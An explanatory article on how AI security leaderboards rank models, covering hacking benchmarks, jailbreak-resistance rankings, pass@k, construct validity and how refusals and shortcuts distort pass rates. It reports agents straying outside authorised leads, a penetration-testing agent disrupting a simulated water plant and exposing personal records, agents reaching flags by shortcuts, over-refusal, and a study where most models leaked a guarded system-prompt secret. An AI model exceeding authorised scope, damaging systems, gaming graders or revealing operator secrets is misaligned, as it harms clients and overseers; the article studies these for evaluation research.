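# What an AI security leaderboard measures: skill, usefulness, safety posture or willingness to act

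## How a security leaderboard turns test runs into a ranking

An AI security leaderboard is a table, usually public, that ranks AI models by their results on a set of computer-security tests. In most of these tests, the model has to break into a practice system, make a program crash, or fix the fault behind a crash. In others, testers try to talk the model into helping with an attack that it should refuse. Security companies, benchmarking firms and nonprofits publish these tables, and what earns a high rank varies a good deal between tables.

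A test from November 2026 shows how much a single rank can leave out. A Security, an Israeli company, compared seven language models as attackers of web applications. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the top two were from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other five were closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The comparison included no Anthropic models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. It was also the cheapest, at $0.81 per confirmed finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. But it strayed most often from its leads, the suspected weak spots it was given to investigate. It reported something outside the lead on at least 4.5% of them, compared with under 2.5% for every other model.

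DeepSeek's first place is based only on its 93% result. Neither its low price nor its straying affected the ranking. A Security's researchers noted, however, that straying matters to defenders, because an agent that leaves its lead may touch systems nobody has authorised it to test.

The margin was also narrow. A Security built its practice applications with ARENA, an open-source generator that plants known flaws behind realistic defences. Each application had 14 planted flaws, so 93% corresponds to 13 flaws, and 86%, the score of both GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, corresponds to 12. The applications were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Every model worked through the same 100 leads three times.

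The test was run by a vendor, A Security, which sells AI that continuously breaks into its customers' systems, as Fortune (2026) described. Each model ran the company's own four-agent attack system, so the result most directly shows which model works best in that system. The cost figures cover only the four attacking agents. A full scan would cost more because it also involves discovery, browser use, reporting and coordination. A Security priced GLM 5.3 at the model's official rates and the other models at what the company had actually spent. It ran DeepSeek through one fixed hosting provider, after earlier runs through another had seen heavy fallback (requests passing to a backup), and the timings depend on such choices.

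Other rankings only partly support the headline about Chinese models. BB Arena, a web-hacking leaderboard whose operator also sells practice systems for training AI, ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third on 25 November, one task behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but GLM-5.3 only twelfth. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on it, matched the level the best closed models had reached half a year earlier.

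### What the tasks ask for

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not mean to allow, such as reading another customer's records. An exploit is an input or series of steps that uses the flaw. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, often just a file that crashes the program. A patch is a code change that removes the flaw without breaking the program's proper functions.

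*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) turned these into three task types. The agent must find a new vulnerability in a detect task, attack a specific one in an exploit task, and repair a specific one in a patch task. The tasks are based on bug bounties, the rewards that software owners pay to people who report flaws, and the awards ranged from $10 to $30,485. *CyberGym-E2E* covers discovery, proof of concept and patch in a single benchmark, with 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects.

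Many offensive tests are capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, which security people used for training and contests long before AI models could attempt them. The designer hides a string of text, the flag, behind a vulnerability, and anyone who submits the string passes. The format suits automatic testing because a program can grade the answer by comparing two strings.

### From one task to a place in the table

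One patch task on Vals AI's *CyberBench* uses libxml2, a library that many other programs use to read XML documents. The library has a flaw that makes it read memory it has already released. The agent receives the source code, a file that makes the library crash, and the crash report, and it has to edit the code so that the crash stops.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that acts on that text. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. In this literature, an agent is the model and the harness together. TrustedSec, a security firm, used about the simplest harness possible in its test of attacks on a practice web shop. The model got a web address, some context, one tool for sending requests, another for encoding text, and five to ten turns. Vals AI uses a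 general coding harness called mini-swe-agent.

The tester then has to decide when the agent must stop. Some testers limit the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of 70 short tasks. Others limit time. The cloud-security company Wiz stops every run on its *Cyber Model Arena* after 1,000 seconds (less than 17 minutes) and scores whatever the agent has produced by then. A limit like that rules out a task as long as attacking a whole simulated company network, for which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens.

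When the agent stops, a program on these boards grades the result as a pass or a fail. For the libxml2 task, the grader compiles the edited code, runs it on the crash file again, and compares its behaviour on hidden inputs with that of the maintainers' fixed version. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an earlier DeepSeek model, rewrote the code near where the symptom appeared, and failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed how the parser manages the data's lifetime, and passed. Vals AI also counts refusals as failures.

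Most graders check only the outcome, not how the model reached it. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, reviewed a score of 11 out of 11 at the security company Enclave and found that five of the passes used methods the test's designers had not planned.

Because models choose their words partly at random, the same agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Testers therefore repeat the run. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent passes on a single attempt, commonly averaged over several runs; pass@k is the share that it passes at least once in k attempts. If an agent passes a given task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

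pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so an agent that passes every task half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%. Another agent might always pass the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest. Its pass@1 is also 50%, and so is its pass@3.

The choice between the two figures can change the winner, as it would have in A Security's test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led per run, but GLM 5.3 comes first by pass@3 because it was the only model to find every flaw at least once across the three runs. The lead also changed in BB Arena, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the most tasks on the first attempt, 17 of 100, but Claude Opus 5 overtook it once retries counted. Either measure is defensible. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* explains that the company reported pass@3 because practitioners often retry a tool and act on the best result. That reasoning holds where the user can tell which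 attempt worked, as an attacker who has just got in usually can. The Wiz board now orders its entries by pass@1.

Pass rates are also noisy when models get only a few attempts at each challenge. TrustedSec, which gave each model 100 attempts per challenge, pointed out that with ten attempts, pass rates of 10% and 30% differ by only two passes. Three attempts per challenge is more common because each attempt costs money.

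The tester ends up with a grid that has a row for each model, a column for each task, and a pass or fail in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page shows a grid of 10 models by 24 tasks, with only 28% of the cells filled in. With so many gaps, the models' averages may be based on different tasks.

Even with a full grid, a leaderboard has to use some weighting to combine the results. Wiz's board has 221 challenges on flaws in code, 54 on the interfaces programs use to exchange data, 29 on web CTFs and 23 on cloud systems. Wiz averages the scores within each category, then averages the four results, which gives one cloud challenge nearly ten times the weight of one code challenge. This is defensible because code would otherwise dominate the overall score, but it affects the order. The entries in fifteenth and eighteenth place score 66.9% and 64.7% overall. If every challenge counted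 equally, they would score about 53% and 62%, and their order would be reversed.

The last step is to sort the models by score, which discards the size of the gaps between them. In early November, GPT-6 Sol ranked second on CyberBench with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon ranked third with 77.86%. The benchmark has 116 tasks, so each task is worth almost a percentage point, and a gap of 0.12 points is very weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

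### Attack, repair and restraint under one name

Wiz's board is an example of the offensive kind. Its agents look for flaws in source code, attack live web interfaces, capture flags and exploit badly configured cloud accounts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led it with 77.2%, in a plain harness with a single command-line tool. Wiz ranks each pairing of model and harness, so one model may appear several times at widely separated ranks. At launch, the board had 257 challenges in five areas and no time limit. The rules have since changed, so scores from launch are not comparable with current ones.

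CyberBench also tests defense. Its first track has 60 tasks, in which the agent gets source code with no hint of where the flaw is and must produce a file that crashes the program. The second has 56 patch tasks like the one on libxml2. Nearly all the tasks involve memory errors and similar faults in open-source code, and Vals AI itself notes that the benchmark does not cover web applications, identity systems or network intrusion. An agent ranks high here by being good at finding and fixing one family of bugs. An entry named Wonder led in November with 80.36%.

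*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the same vocabulary for a nearly opposite test, meant to measure how hard it is to make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse and its developer's filters and monitors. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal when it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one with FAR.AI's toolkit. Models with higher estimated costs rank higher. The estimates ran from $58 for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for the two highest-ranked models. FAR.AI describes the measure as a floor because it covers only the attacks the team ran.

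An agent does well on Wiz's board by carrying out many attacks, while a model does well on FAR.AI's by helping with few. A model could do well on both or badly on both, so a reader who sees only "first on an AI security leaderboard" cannot tell which kind of success it was. Other leaderboards share this ambiguity. F5, which sells network and application security, also ranks resistance in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. One score covers common jailbreaks and prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into the material that a model reads), and the other covers longer attacks on agents. A newer tracker from the start-up Gray Swan, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covered in December 2026, also measures the model's own conduct, including how often it cheats to get a good score.

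### Who reads the rankings

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* identified two main audiences, policymakers and companies' security teams, who both need to predict what a model can do and whether they can deploy it safely. For policymakers, a score may come to have legal effect. An American executive order of 2 June 2026, quoted by the Combating Terrorism Center, directed agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking cyber capability and to use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's network test by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The models in that test ran with their safeguards disabled, which suits planning a defence against the worst case much better than choosing a product.

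Buyers have narrower questions. FAR.AI proposes making its minimum standard for safeguards a condition of public procurement. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had in mind companies that host an open-weight model themselves and need to know how it behaves by default. Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which ranks models by how well they find vulnerabilities in a codebase, is for software teams that want to scan their own code. Its stated purpose is to help them decide which models to run, and how often, on a given budget, so it lists the cost of each run beside the score. A run cost $55.98 for the first-place model and $5.60 for the tenth.

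## Four things one score may reflect

Anyone who treats a high rank as proof of hacking skill is inferring something that nobody observed directly. Psychologists faced this problem decades before anyone ranked AI models, when they needed a way to decide whether their tests for anxiety or intelligence measured those traits.

### Constructs and construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that a tester assumes people have and show in their test performance. On an AI leaderboard, the construct is an attribute of a model, such as skill at breaking into web applications. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct.

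A test can be useful even when nobody knows what it measures. An employer may find that applicants who are good at arranging blocks later do well on the job, and may hire on that basis. But anyone who says what the score means has to consider other explanations. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. More data can help decide between them. In the example, the scores also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68) and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

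Psychologists call evidence convergent when a score correlates with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant when it does not correlate with measures of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. On a hacking leaderboard, the convergent check would test whether high-ranking models also do well on other hacking tests. The discriminant check would test whether the ranking correlates with traits it should not measure, such as how readily the models agree to dubious requests in general.

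Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take the test. If students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, their low scores don't show that they are weak at mathematics. The equivalent for AI agents is reading the transcripts of their runs. A reader can easily tell a refusal from a failed exploit in a transcript, but Vals AI, for example, counts both as failures. Cronbach and Meehl also thought it naive to ask whether a test as a whole is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A CyberBench score could be good evidence that a model can repair memory errors in open-source code but poor evidence that it can break into a company's network.

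*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extended validity from what a score means to how people use it. On Messick's account, harm from using a score counts against its validity if a fault in the measurement caused the harm. He named two such faults. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, called the construct. A company encounters this fault when it treats an agent's rank as evidence that the agent is fit to test live systems, although nobody checked whether it breaks things. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can lower a score, as when dense wording makes poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge, or raise one, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. On a test of hacking skill, a refusal lowers the score in this way, and a published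 answer raises it.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how the score is used. Messick pointed out that reading skill belongs in a score meant to predict success at something that requires reading. Refusals distort the score if a government wants to know how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. But a security team that wants to know how often the model it can buy will finish a job should count every refusal as a failure.

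Some theorists reject this broad idea of validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition leaves out how the scores are used. The disagreement matters less for leaderboards than it might seem, because both sides need to know why the scores differ. But the narrower view also raises the question of whether a benchmark measures a single attribute at all. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined this question for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found that no single underlying dimension accounted for the tested models' responses. The total score therefore does not isolate one tendency to refuse.

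### How well AI benchmarks justify their scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the builders of AI benchmarks do this kind of work. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out those that plainly did not qualify, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. For each one, the reviewers answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its builders claimed.

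Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as tends to happen with ideas like harmlessness. Of the benchmarks, 61% measured a composite of several abilities. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

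These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review covers only peer-reviewed conference papers, so it excludes leaderboards that companies publish themselves, such as those of Wiz and Vals AI.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Builders should:

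- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose representative tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test items leaking into training data
- compare models statistically
- analyse errors
- argue explicitly for construct validity

The advice on definitions includes scoring the parts of a composite separately, which few security leaderboards do. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrates the advice on measuring only the phenomenon. Its builders gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not be mistaken for bad reasoning. Similarly, a hacking test could count refusals separately so that they do not look like a lack of skill.

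*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety is harder to define than coding or mathematics, because what counts as harm depends on the setting and on competing interests. Only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, external regulation or social standard. Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem with aggressiveness. If one psychologist takes the word to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. The term "AI security" can cause the same confusion, as it does with the Wiz and FAR.AI leaderboards.

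### Skill, usefulness, safety posture and willingness to act

Skill, or capability, is what a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, under stated conditions that include the tools, time and number of tokens it may use. The words "if it tried" separate skill from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between capability evaluations, which test what a system can and cannot do, and impact evaluations, which measure its effects in real use, typically with human subjects.

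Those effects are closer to usefulness, the value of a system's output to a given user after accounting for cost, errors and checking. Usefulness varies with the user. A bank with its own testers can sort through a long list of doubtful findings, but the same list may overwhelm a start-up with no security staff.

Safety posture covers whether a model refuses harmful requests, how strong the safeguards around it are, and how carefully it acts during permitted work. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could refuse every harmful request and still crash a user's systems during a permitted task.

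Willingness to act has two parts. Willingness proper is readiness to take on a task when asked, and a system that lacks it refuses. Initiative is how far a system persists with a task and takes steps nobody asked for. One agent may accept every task but give up at the first error message, while another may refuse half its tasks but, on those it accepts, move on to machines the task didn't mention.

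Whether a refusal is appropriate can depend on who is asking. A model shows restraint when it refuses to help a stranger break into a hospital's network, but refusing to help the hospital's own security staff test that network is over-refusal and makes the model less useful to them. The model may be unable to tell the two apart because their requests can be worded identically.

In practice, a model can have some of the four properties without the others. A capable model that refuses gets a zero for every task it declines, as would a model that lacks the skill to start. If the capable model is open-weight, somebody may later train the refusals away and find the skill intact, so a policymaker would be wrong to find its low score reassuring. A willing model that tries and fails also gets zeros, but its low score is more reassuring, at least until someone runs the model with a better harness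 or a larger budget.

One recorded example of a model that is able and willing but damages the client's system comes from a small student project at Stanford. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* describes the project, which studied penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Ho ran four models against a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant, and scored what they found separately from what they did to the target. At the water plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of the 10 known flaws and no other model found more than 2, so a leaderboard based only on findings would have put Claude Haiku far ahead. But during its run, the plant passed only 17% of the automatic checks, made every 20 seconds, that it still worked and its chemical levels were safe.

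On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 flaws and did a different kind of damage. The site stayed up throughout, but the agent exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats.

A careful model may also produce findings that nobody needs. Suppose that an agent stays in scope, breaks nothing and reports thirty real flaws on a server that the client will switch off next week. The agent has shown skill and care, but the client has gained nothing useful. Two of Ho's models, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B, did no recorded harm in either scenario, but they also matched at most one known flaw in each, and many of their reported snippets matched nothing. Their lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of care, because an agent that never gets in has little chance to do damage. Each model had a single run per scenario, and Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking.

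Indiscriminate caution can raise a safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark on which models read records of what agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to success on safe and on unsafe records, the program would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

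The same result can count as a strength on one benchmark and a weakness on another. Hacking benchmarks treat a completed task as a sign of skill. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as AgentHarm use task completion to measure agents' willingness to carry out harmful tasks. Completing a task takes both willingness and skill, so an unskilled agent can look safe on AgentHarm and a cautious one can look weak on a CTF.

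A captured flag may count against a model too. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave each of 363 models a secret string and an order to protect it. They had an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, steered by a researcher, try to talk the models into revealing the string, and 296 did. They argue that a capture shows that a model put a user's request above its operator's instruction at least once. A failed attempt shows only that the techniques they tried did not work. Similarly, one legitimate solve on an offensive leaderboard proves that a model can do the task at least sometimes, but a failure may mean that it lacked the skill, ran out of budget or declined to start.

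### How a pass rate mixes them

Simple arithmetic captures part of this mixture. Let P be the pass rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as completed by whatever route. Let a be the attempt rate, the share of tasks that the model tries instead of refusing. Let g be the chance of a legitimate solve once the model has tried. And let s be the chance of a shortcut, a route to a pass that does not need the tested skill, when there is no legitimate solve. Then

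P = a × [g + (1 − g) × s]

The part in brackets is the chance that the model passes a task it attempts. The model solves the task properly with probability g, and in the remaining 1 − g of cases it may still pass by a shortcut. Refused tasks score zero, so the formula multiplies the bracket by a.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Model A refuses 40 of them, solves 70% of the other 60, and never takes a shortcut. It passes 42 tasks, so P = 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. Model B attempts all 100 and solves 35. It passes a fifth of the other 65, or 13 tasks, by taking a shortcut, so P = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.48. Model B ranks higher, although it is half as skilled as Model A on the tasks each attempted. If the leaderboard ranked models by solve rate, the share of all tasks solved without a shortcut, Model A would lead by 42% to 35%.

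The three quantities behind P cannot be recovered from P alone, because one equation cannot determine three unknowns. Models B, C, D and E in this table would tie.

| Model | Attempt rate (a) | Legitimate solves once tried (g) | Shortcuts when not solved (s) | Pass rate (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.42 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.48 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
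| E | 1.00 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Model E cannot solve any of the tasks, and Model C solves four fifths of the tasks it attempts. A pass rate of 0.48 is compatible with any value of g from 0 to 1, but a model with that pass rate must have attempted at least 48% of the tasks.

A tester who also counts refusals knows a, and can divide P by a to get the pass rate on attempted tasks. That rate is 0.70 for Model A and 0.48 for Model B, which reverses their order. Separating g from s takes more work, because someone has to examine how the model got each pass, and the distinction is not always clear. An unplanned method, like those Tsarimi found at Enclave, counts toward g if it needed the skill under test, and otherwise toward s. Even then, g may understate the skill of a model that tries a shortcut first, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly.

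The formula always holds as a way of sorting results into refusals, solves and shortcuts, but treating g as the model's skill on the whole test assumes that the refused tasks are like the attempted ones. They may well differ, because a model might refuse the tasks that look most like real attacks, and these could also be the hardest. If Model A would have solved only 20% of the 40 tasks it refused, its skill on the full set would be 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.50 instead of 0.70. Without the assumption, its skill could be anywhere from 0.42, if it would have failed every refused task, to 0.82, if it would have solved them all. Even the lowest figure is higher than Model B's 0.35, so the results still show that Model A is more skilled, but not that it is twice as skilled.

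P does not measure usefulness or careful conduct. A run that disables a water plant while reaching the flag earns the same single pass as a run that disturbs nothing, and a pass that costs $30 counts as much as one that costs $1. Restraint affects P only by lowering a, so a model can lose places for declining things it ought to decline. Initiative has no separate term, but it can affect both g and s, since a persistent agent may solve tasks that others abandon and may also find the answer file.

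### When one number is enough

Single scores have advantages. Carro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, describe ranking systems by one number as "easy and actionable", although they add that it often matters much more to know when and why models fail. Anyone can compare two pass rates at a glance. Automatic grading also takes little effort and leaves little room for opinion. Splitting P into its parts leaves more room for opinion, because two people reading the same transcript may disagree about whether a route was legitimate.

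A pass rate also ranks models correctly by skill under conditions that a tester can sometimes meet. If every model attempts every task and none finds a shortcut, then a = 1, s = 0 and P equals g. Coming close to these conditions is often enough. Suppose each model attempts at least 95% of the tasks and finds shortcuts on at most 5% of those it attempts but cannot otherwise solve. P then lies between 0.95g and 0.05 + 0.95g, so a model that leads by more than five percentage points in P must have a higher g, ignoring chance variation between runs.

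The order is also correct if a and s are far from these ideal values but the same for every model, because P then rises whenever g does. Errors come from differences between models, as with A and B, which testers can partly control. Running models with their safeguards disabled, as AISI did in its network test, should push attempt rates towards 1. Building new practice applications, as A Security did, leaves no published answers for an agent to find, though it does not rule out other shortcuts.

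## Skill: what a pass and a failure show

Most people who consult a hacking leaderboard want to know g, the chance that a model solves a task legitimately once it has tried. The word "tried" is clear enough for a person but not for a computer program. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), tries to give it a meaning that testers could use. They proposed that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it tried.

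### What it takes to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin explain their account through an imaginary expert, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin could judge one vase correctly by guessing, so an auction house would want to see him judge many correctly before crediting him with the ability. The same goes for models. A program that picked every word at random would eventually write a working exploit, but nobody would call it a skilled hacker.

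Kevin can also fail without lacking the ability. He might misjudge a vase because the room is dark or he is distracted. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. People who test language models often overlook this distinction. Rewording a question or asking for step-by-step reasoning can improve a model's results a good deal without changing the model. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a change in performance but not in competence.

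Reliability and competence together suggest a simple definition, that a model can do X if there is some set of conditions, such as a prompt, tools and a time limit, under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use this definition without stating it, but they reject it because even reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have seen every vase with its label before and remembered the answers. Or he may be sorting the vases by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

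Researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset used to test its understanding of cause and effect. BERT, an early language model, seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it relied largely on cues such as how many words the sentences shared.

The condition about trying is meant to exclude such cases. On the full account, a model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant tasks whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at X. Sorting by wear is not an attempt to detect forgeries, so Kevin's successes would not count.

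### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for the best explanation of a model's output, without claiming that models have intentions. Their test is that if an answer is an attempt at X, it should change when the problem changes and stay the same when only the presentation changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, it should answer 58 for 24 + 34 and still answer 57 for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check.

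A similar check could work for hacking. Suppose an agent breaks into a practice web shop through a flaw in the login form. A tester could move the flaw to the search box and check that the agent changes its attack. The tester could then move the flaw back, change only the shop's name and colours, and check that the attack stays the same. An agent that recognised the shop by name and repeated a published solution would do badly on both tests.

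Testers who follow this approach run many tasks under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and score the rest. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as testers discard more outputs.

Harding and Sharadin also concede several limits to their test. It cannot separate two activities that always produce the same outputs. In some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the wording changes the problem, and nobody knows exactly how much rewording it takes to rule out memory. Behaviour can always have more than one explanation, so they suggest also examining the computation inside the model. Agents add a difficulty that Harding and Sharadin left for later work. An agent's run may have a hundred steps, some aimed at the flaw and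 others at finding the answer elsewhere.

Any account of this kind faces an objection about models that cannot try. If a developer trained a model so thoroughly against writing hate speech that no prompt could elicit any, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it can. Philosophers have discussed the human version of this problem since the 1960s, with cases like a woman who would dance well if trying did not make her too nervous to dance. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could borrow an existing amendment, under which a model can do X only if some action that would typically lead to X is practically available to it. They measure availability by how likely the model is to take the action, so the perfectly trained model lacks the ability. They think actual refusal training mostly leaves abilities intact, because it is far from perfect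 and can be undone by jailbreaks and light further training.

They handle perfect content filters differently. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the product would lack the ability, but the model inside it would still have it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap, which nobody can break while it is wrapped. So anyone making a claim about skill has to specify whether they mean the bare model or the product. Carro and colleagues built this distinction into their framework for describing evaluations, under which testers should record the system's identity and the test conditions, such as its tools, settings and token limit.

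*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a rival definition of capability that doesn't depend on whether the model tries. It treats capability as the probability that a model gets a task right within a fixed computing budget. Tasks with a probability near zero are out of reach, tasks above a chosen threshold are reliably solvable, and the rest lie in between. Capability defined this way is easier to measure, and the threshold keeps lucky guesses from counting as reliable success. But a model that refuses a task gets the same low probability as one that is too weak for it, and a memorised answer raises the probability as much as one the model works out.

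### Why a failure shows little

Evaluators often assume that a failure does not show inability, whereas a success shows ability. The first assumption follows from Harding and Sharadin's account, in which a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under some set of conditions. Finding one such set is enough to show that the model has the ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, a tester would have to rule out every possible prompt, harness and time limit. A failed run may reflect a refusal, an exhausted budget, the wrong tools or bad luck, since even a model that succeeds reliably can sometimes fail.

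Repeating a failed run only helps show whether the failure was bad luck. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures do not rule out a fairly capable model. A model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 attempts in a row about as often. In either case, the same model might do much better in another harness.

Failures are more informative when somebody reads them. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, described running Claude models and four open-weight models against 54 practice websites, with no source code and no hints. Koyalwar read 54 failed runs by hand. The agent failed to find the flaw in only one of them. In 46, it attacked the right flaw but could not finish. One agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it did not encode an ampersand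 properly. Another read the right server name in a file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

These look like slips of performance, similar to Kevin's bad light. But an agent that makes the same slip on every run does not reliably succeed in those conditions, whatever its skill. Koyalwar could not tell how many of the failed agents lacked the skill to finish and how many would have finished with a better prompt or more turns. Two methods of separating these groups gave answers that differed by a factor of about five. Koyalwar therefore describes the solve rates as "a floor rather than a ceiling".

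The same reasoning makes it harder to compare models. Most leaderboards use one harness for every model, which Harding and Sharadin consider unfair because a prompt or tool that helps one model may hinder another. They would compare each model in the conditions that suit it best, excluding prompts that give the answer away. A leaderboard with a common harness therefore ranks models by their performance in that harness, and this ranking may differ from the order of their abilities.

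The second half of the asymmetry, that a success shows ability, needs two qualifications. First, a model that rarely succeeds can still pass if it gets enough attempts. With a 5% success rate, it has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten. Whether 5% amounts to an ability depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, success in any situation may be a concern, and an attacker who can retry unnoticed might be content with one success in twenty. Second, the pass has to come from the skill under test, which researchers can check only by looking at how the agent got the flag.

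### Where the flags came from

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, did this for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four CTF benchmarks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All six ran in D-CIPHER, a harness in which a planning agent assigns work to other agents. Each attempt had a spending limit of $3.

The team's auditing tool, CTF-ABACUS, puts all the agents' actions into one sequence and pairs each with the response it got. A language-model judge labels each action with a technique and a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting them. The judge also identifies the first action that actually exploited the target, and the tool finds where the flag first appears. A flag that came from the target counts as a genuine solve if it appeared after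 that action. If no exploit preceded it, the tool records the exploit as undemonstrated. The remaining flags came from an outside source or appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and people reviewed every flag that appeared first in reasoning.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They got 72.9% of them by executing an attack, and this share ranged from 62% to 87% between benchmarks. For another 10.9%, reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out the flag in its reasoning without running anything. The remaining 16.2% had neither an executed attack nor confirmed reasoning to support them. Most of these (151 flags) were exposed, meaning the agent could read them without carrying out the attack. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

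The strict criterion accepts only executed attacks, which is probably too narrow. A model that breaks a weak cipher entirely in its reasoning has shown skill at breaking ciphers. If those cases count, 83.8% of the flags had support.

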